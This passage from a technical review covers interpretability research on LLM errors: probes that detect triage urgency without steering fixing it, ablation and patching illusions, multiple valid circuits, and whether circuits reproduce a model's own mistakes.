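Urgency may be much harder to read at the token just before the answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) probed three newer models on 60 triage cases. The probes identified emergencies from the patient's description with an AUROC of at least 0.95. At the token just before the answer, the AUROC fell to about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.8 in Gemma 3 12B, and chance in Qwen3-8B. The probes read sparse autoencoder features, which reproduced Qwen's vectors poorly, so some information may have been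 lost in the conversion. The paper's steering and feature ablations in Gemma 3 4B changed at most two of 60 answers.

Other work shows more directly that detecting a behaviour and controlling it can involve different directions. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places such as "Norlandia". A probe separated real names from invented ones perfectly, but adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model refuse less often. This gap depends on the behaviour, since a single direction both detected and controlled whether the model wrapped its output in code formatting.

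*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested the reverse case by removing the corrupted value that a probe was detecting in a model's earlier working. The probe's alarm rate fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve in proportion.

### Was the intervention too weak or too simple?

The net gain from steering along the truthfulness direction was still growing at the highest strength tested, which suggests that a stronger or better-aimed change might have corrected more errors. Basu and colleagues don't report the length of Qwen's own vectors, so it is hard to tell whether a strength of 10 was a large change. Galeone and colleagues attribute a smaller Qwen model's tolerance for strong steering to its unusually long residual-stream vectors.

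Steering can work better with a different direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, limiting each direction to the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference between averages. The triage study already used the difference between averages for its last two methods, so steering with a probe's direction can't explain their limited success.

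Sadeghi and Becker also found that steering mostly changed answers that were already unstable. When they steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions, refusals rose by 18–44 percentage points for errors that varied between attempts, but only 2–5 points for errors that the models repeated. The triage errors that steering corrected may also have been unstable. Sampling Qwen's original answers several times could have shown whether they were.

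Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had even less success in *Detection Without Correction*. They steered seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B, along a direction derived from a probe, but corrected none of the models' wrong trivia answers at any of six strengths. They note that the signal may not be causal, or that changing one layer at one position may be too crude. Trivia is also a harder test for steering, because a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't specify which name or date is correct, whereas triage needs only a shift towards more urgent care.

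Some repairs do work. Ravulapalli and Chadha report that steering guided by a probe corrected some errors about which items a prompt had paired. In the coin-flipping experiments, removing single attention heads corrected errors.

### Is the error spread over many components?

Basu and colleagues favour a third explanation, in which Qwen's decision depends on many components that no single direction can capture. They cite the low ranks of the emergency words and the lack of any effect from the sparse autoencoder. Neither result is strong support, since the words were unlikely to begin a reply and the autoencoder intervention may not have worked. The partial success of one direction is as consistent with a weak intervention as with this explanation. Basu and colleagues propose changing several layers at once in future work, which would be a more direct test.

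The three explanations can apply to different results. The 98.2% probe score is the result most likely to reflect information that Qwen doesn't use. The steady improvement as the direction was applied more strongly suggests that the direction does affect the answer, but was applied too weakly or captured only part of the decision.

### How far the results apply

Only Qwen, a small model from 2024, provides useful evidence of a gap between the information that can be read inside a model and the answers it gives. Only 12 of the hazards came from real messages, and Qwen detected three of them. The results therefore don't establish the general failure of inference-time methods that the study's title suggests.

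Triage scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask for and score the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models on four emergency cases. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time with the original multiple-choice instructions and 50% of the time with free text. Every free-text answer counted as a miss recommended same-day care.

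Stronger models can still state a correct judgement and then fail to act on it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment. In 3.1–9.1% of cases, their reasoning named the right next step but their final decision did not follow it. This result compares two parts of the models' written output, so it doesn't show what information they had internally.

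Basu and colleagues suggest changing the model's weights through training instead of steering its vectors. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that training on simulated patients cut unsafe treatment recommendations from 6.2% to 0.8%, though the trained model still recommended too little urgency in 12.9% of cases. Basu and colleagues also propose using a probe to flag risky cases for human review. The probe's output would only need to correlate reliably with danger, but a classifier that reads the patient's message directly might work just as well.

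## Do the located components cause the errors?

In the triage study, researchers could detect a signal of danger inside a model, but changing the signal corrected few of the model's mistakes. The result illustrates a general objection to mechanistic explanations of errors. Researchers may have found where an error becomes visible, or where they can alter the answer, without having found what produced the error. This objection combines several claims, which need different replies.

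### Observing a signal

A lens or probe only observes the model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy to check interpretability claims against their evidence. The lowest level covers associations, where two things occur together. The middle level covers interventions, where changing one thing changes another. The top level covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

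"This head caused this error" is a counterfactual claim, and a lens reading only provides an association. Researchers can test the claim by intervening, which is unusually easy in language models because they can rerun exactly the same prompt with a single internal value changed. The rest of the objection concerns what such reruns can show.

### Ablation can create states the model never enters

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how ablation can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options, and Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons that seemed important for the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Setting all 12 to zero cut this lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on reworded questions and on ten new ones.

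The model depended on a constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The earlier result therefore doesn't establish that the neurons help the model recall particular capitals.

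A random control shows that the effect depends on which neurons are removed, but not that the selected neurons do anything specific to the question. Mean or resample ablation can test this because both leave a component's usual output roughly in place. The six heads behind off-by-one addition, for example, passed this test.

Resampling is less of a safeguard when researchers test a whole circuit. They usually replace everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the full model's, which is called faithfulness. This replacement alters the inputs to the circuit's own components, an effect that Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size from four automated search methods. Even when faithfulness was measured with resampling, the circuit rated more faithful reproduced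 the model's answers less well on new prompts in 13.2–24.4% of the pairs.

Zero ablation could be much worse than resampling. On a task that involves comparing years, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs with zero ablation and 4.4% with resampling. The pairs came from random edits to a known circuit. Geng and colleagues then restored some of the full model's internal signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had ranked higher, and this reversed the ranking in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contributed to the wrong rankings. However, the test on new prompts also replaced everything outside the circuit, so it can't directly show which circuit better describes the intact model.

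### Other components may compensate

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

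Ablating a layer should lower the top answer's logit by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. These changes usually made up for only part of the lost contribution.

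An error can therefore persist after the removal of a head that helped to produce it. Conversely, if removing a head corrects an error, some of the correction may come from how later layers respond. To separate these effects, researchers can measure the head's direct contribution as well as the result of ablating it, hold later components at their original values, or ablate likely backups together.

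### Changing an answer without finding its cause

Patching can produce an error that resembles one models make on their own. Yavuz asked models two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. When models fail on such questions, they typically give the intermediate answer, "Denmark". Yavuz took questions that the models answered correctly and replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with values from a prompt that asked only for the first step. The models then began their answer with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never made the models prefer the intermediate answer.

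The experiment shows that these neurons can produce this type of error. But Yavuz applied patching only to questions the models had answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the same neurons cause a model to output "Denmark" without intervention.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap between locating a fact and changing it. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they added noise to the subject and restored internal values to find the layers that carried the fact. They then used ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If the restoration test shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies.

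The test results did not predict how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between the test result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the test result raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for the restoration test to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the restoration test added at most 3.2 percentage points.

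They still think the restoration test shows where information about a fact appears during processing, but they treat where an edit can override that information as a separate question. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the source of an error, and the failed repairs in the triage study don't prove that the researchers were looking in the wrong place.

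### Patching illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an intervention can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their concern is with patches that replace only one direction within a component, not the whole component. They illustrate it with a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three internal values:

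h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Only the third value affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 3, so that h = (3, 0, 3), and we patch from a run with input 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. This splits the difference of 2 in h₁ between h₁ and h₂, so h becomes (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 · 1 + 3 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch succeeds completely even though h₃, the value the network uses, is still 3.

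Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on a standard name-completion task. A typical prompt mentions Mary and John going to a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They searched for directions that carry the order of the two names and patched each one from a prompt with the names reversed. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name. Values above 100% mean that the wrong name moved ahead on average.

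| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the direction in the MLP fails them. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output on its own, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the right answer. The search could also find an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

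This may also explain the ROME result. Makelov and colleagues showed that a change along a single direction closely approximates a ROME edit, and that this change has almost no effect without the part that later components don't use. An edit can therefore create a new route to the false answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. A direction may also help predict and control a model even if the model doesn't normally use it. That is a reasonable defence of a method of control, but it doesn't help explain what produced a particular error.

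The problem extends beyond directions that later components ignore. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that a search can combine a direction that merely distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs. In Pythia-1B, they found an intervention that seemed to make a subject's gender determine whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

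They also found an intervention in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. When they removed the two dimensions the intervention used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them, though Sutter and colleagues note that other components could have compensated.

These illusions are most likely in searches for a single direction. They are less likely in the ablation of five false induction heads, because the researchers removed whole heads and chose them for their attention patterns, not for their effect on the answer.

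### More than one explanation may fit

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations per circuit. The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when networks were trained on several tasks at once. This suggests that the problem could be less severe in language models, though nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

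Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that both solve the name-completion task perfectly. One has 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they share only 96. The researchers argue that several mechanisms support the task during normal operation, unlike the backup behaviour in *The Hydra Effect*, where a second component takes over after an ablation.

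Their own figures leave some doubt that the two circuits are parallel mechanisms. Removing only the first circuit left 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy fell to 46%. Either the few connections the circuits share matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is switched off. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* cites other evidence for parallel mechanisms, from a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer at the same time.

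Non-uniqueness may be a particular problem for errors. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons patched in each two-step question. Patching all 12 reversed the model's preference in 28 questions, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead, but only 4 of the 13 where its lead was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, an error made by a small margin will often have several possible corrections, and finding one of them is only weak evidence of what caused the error.

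A circuit may also be too general to explain a specific error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits made of whole components consist largely of the same MLPs, even for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Predictions made in advance are especially useful, because two explanations that fit the same prompts may predict different results on new ones. This is how the copy-suppression account of GPT-2's supposed "factual heads" replaced the original one.

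### Do circuits make the model's own mistakes?

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should also reproduce its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, mainly with GPT-2 small and the name-completion task. One prompt was "Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is "Sara". The study counted an error when the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, which happened in 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

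They then split the prompts by whether the full model was right or wrong, and calculated two percentages for each circuit:

correct agreement = share of the model's correct choices that the circuit also makes

error agreement = share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

With only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right answer instead.

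They compared these percentages with a common measure, normalised faithfulness:

F = (circuit's average margin − empty circuit's average margin) / (model's average margin − empty circuit's average margin)

The margin is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A score of 1 means the circuit's average margin equals the model's, and 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one.

The table shows results with mean ablation. An earlier team worked out the first circuit by hand. Automated methods found the other three by searching for circuits whose output matched the model's, including on prompts the model got wrong.

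| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. It still looks like an almost complete explanation by the usual measure, which averages over all prompts, because the model's errors are so rare. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts without reproducing any of its errors.

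This is a serious problem for any explanation of errors that starts from a circuit for correct behaviour. The study that found the deduction circuit in GPT-2 Medium, for example, didn't test whether the circuit fails on the same problems as the model.

### Why the gap is sometimes smaller

Part of the gap could arise because the model's errors tend to have small margins. If the wrong name's logit is only 0.1 higher than the correct name's, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct choices that the model made by similarly small margins.

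On the name-completion task, every circuit still matched a larger share of these narrow correct choices than of the errors, under every type of ablation. The manual circuit matched 94.9% of those correct choices and 14.8% of the errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points with mean ablation and from 46 to 22 with resampling.

On multiple-choice science questions, matching errors with similarly close correct choices sometimes removed the gap. One circuit for Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 80.0% of all the model's correct choices, but only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of its errors. The circuit reproduced close decisions poorly whether they were right or wrong. In Gemma-2 2B, some gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching.

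The result also varied in a task where a small model had to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct choices. For the manual circuit, switching from mean ablation to resampling cut the gap between these two rates from 41 points to 8, but mainly because the share of correct choices it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if both rates are high.

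The rarity of errors can't explain every gap. Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find its circuit for the harder science questions. The circuit, which kept 1% of the network's connections, matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its errors.

In a follow-up on name completion with ACDC, increasing the weight on errors to half the total during the search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

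Some apparent improvements may not reflect a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues filled in the parts outside a circuit with values from prompts that the model had got wrong. This reproduced more errors, but adding a fixed amount to the logit of the repeated name on every prompt worked at least as well. The fixed shift makes the model choose the wrong name more often when the decision is close, but it doesn't explain why the model failed on one prompt and not another.

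### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next asked which omitted parts of the network, if added, would make the manual circuit reproduce the model's errors. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one token position. Their search rewarded additions that reproduced the errors, and penalized losing correct agreement and making the circuit larger. It selected 63 additions, which more than tripled the circuit's size.

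On 26,000 held-out prompts, which included 225 errors, the additions raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct choices. On 5,200 new prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

Two controls strengthen the result. Extensions with the same structure but randomly chosen heads reached 17.3% to 41.3% error agreement, so size alone explains only part of the gain. A fixed shift towards the repeated name, adjusted to give the same correct agreement as the extension, reached 20.4% error agreement, so the selected heads evidently carry information about which prompts the model will get wrong. The gain was smaller with resampling, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to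 97.7%.

The researchers then traced how the additions changed the answer on the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit contains "inhibition" heads, which make later heads avoid the repeated name, and "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. The additions changed the signal from the inhibition heads. When the researchers passed only this altered signal to the name movers in the original circuit, the circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

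The altered signal depended partly on the object in the sentence. The researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. Holding the inhibition heads at their previous values undid 68 of those corrections, which suggests that much of the object's influence passes through these heads. The experiment doesn't show which property of the word matters.

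A second route starts in the first layer, where five heads change the vector at the correct name. Later heads that normally copy the name then attend to it less, while heads that suppress names attend to it more. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

This is better evidence about natural errors than most patching experiments provide, because GPT-2 made the mistakes without intervention and the researchers traced specific wrong answers to specific inputs. But they traced only the errors that the extension newly reproduced, and they ran the object test inside the extended circuit. The full model may also produce the same mistakes through other paths. Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

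### What evidence would support a causal claim

The invented Canada example can show how strong a conclusion each kind of evidence supports. In that example, the model answered "Toronto", and the suspected cause is an attention head in layer 21. The table starts with the weakest evidence, and all results from the third row on are newly invented.

| Evidence | Result in the example | Claim it supports |
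|---|---|---|
| Reading a prediction at each layer | "Ottawa" leads after layer 20 and "Toronto" after layer 21 | The error becomes visible at layer 21 |
| Measuring the head's direct contribution | The head adds 3.0 to "Toronto" and subtracts 0.5 from "Ottawa" | The head favoured the wrong answer in this run |
| Replacing the head's output with its output on other prompts | The model answers "Ottawa" in 44 of 50 replacements, but in none when researchers do the same to other heads in layer 21 | This error depended on what the head wrote for this prompt |
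| Tracing what made the head act this way | Blocking its attention to "Canada" also gives "Ottawa", and restoring only the output it had when reading "Canada" brings "Toronto" back | The error passed from "Canada" through this head |
| Predicting new errors in advance | From the head's activity on 200 new countries, researchers correctly predict 30 of the model's 40 errors, including the wrong city, with 5 false alarms | The head contributes to a general type of error |
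| Correcting the new errors and testing rival explanations | Replacing the head's output corrects 28 of the 30 and leaves 155 of 160 right answers unchanged, while no rival set of components predicts the errors as well | The head is the best-supported explanation of this type of error |

The third row is the first to support the claim that this head caused this error, meaning that the model would probably have answered correctly if the head had behaved as it does on other prompts. Even the last row doesn't show that the head was the only cause, since stronger recall in layer 15 would also have prevented the mistake.
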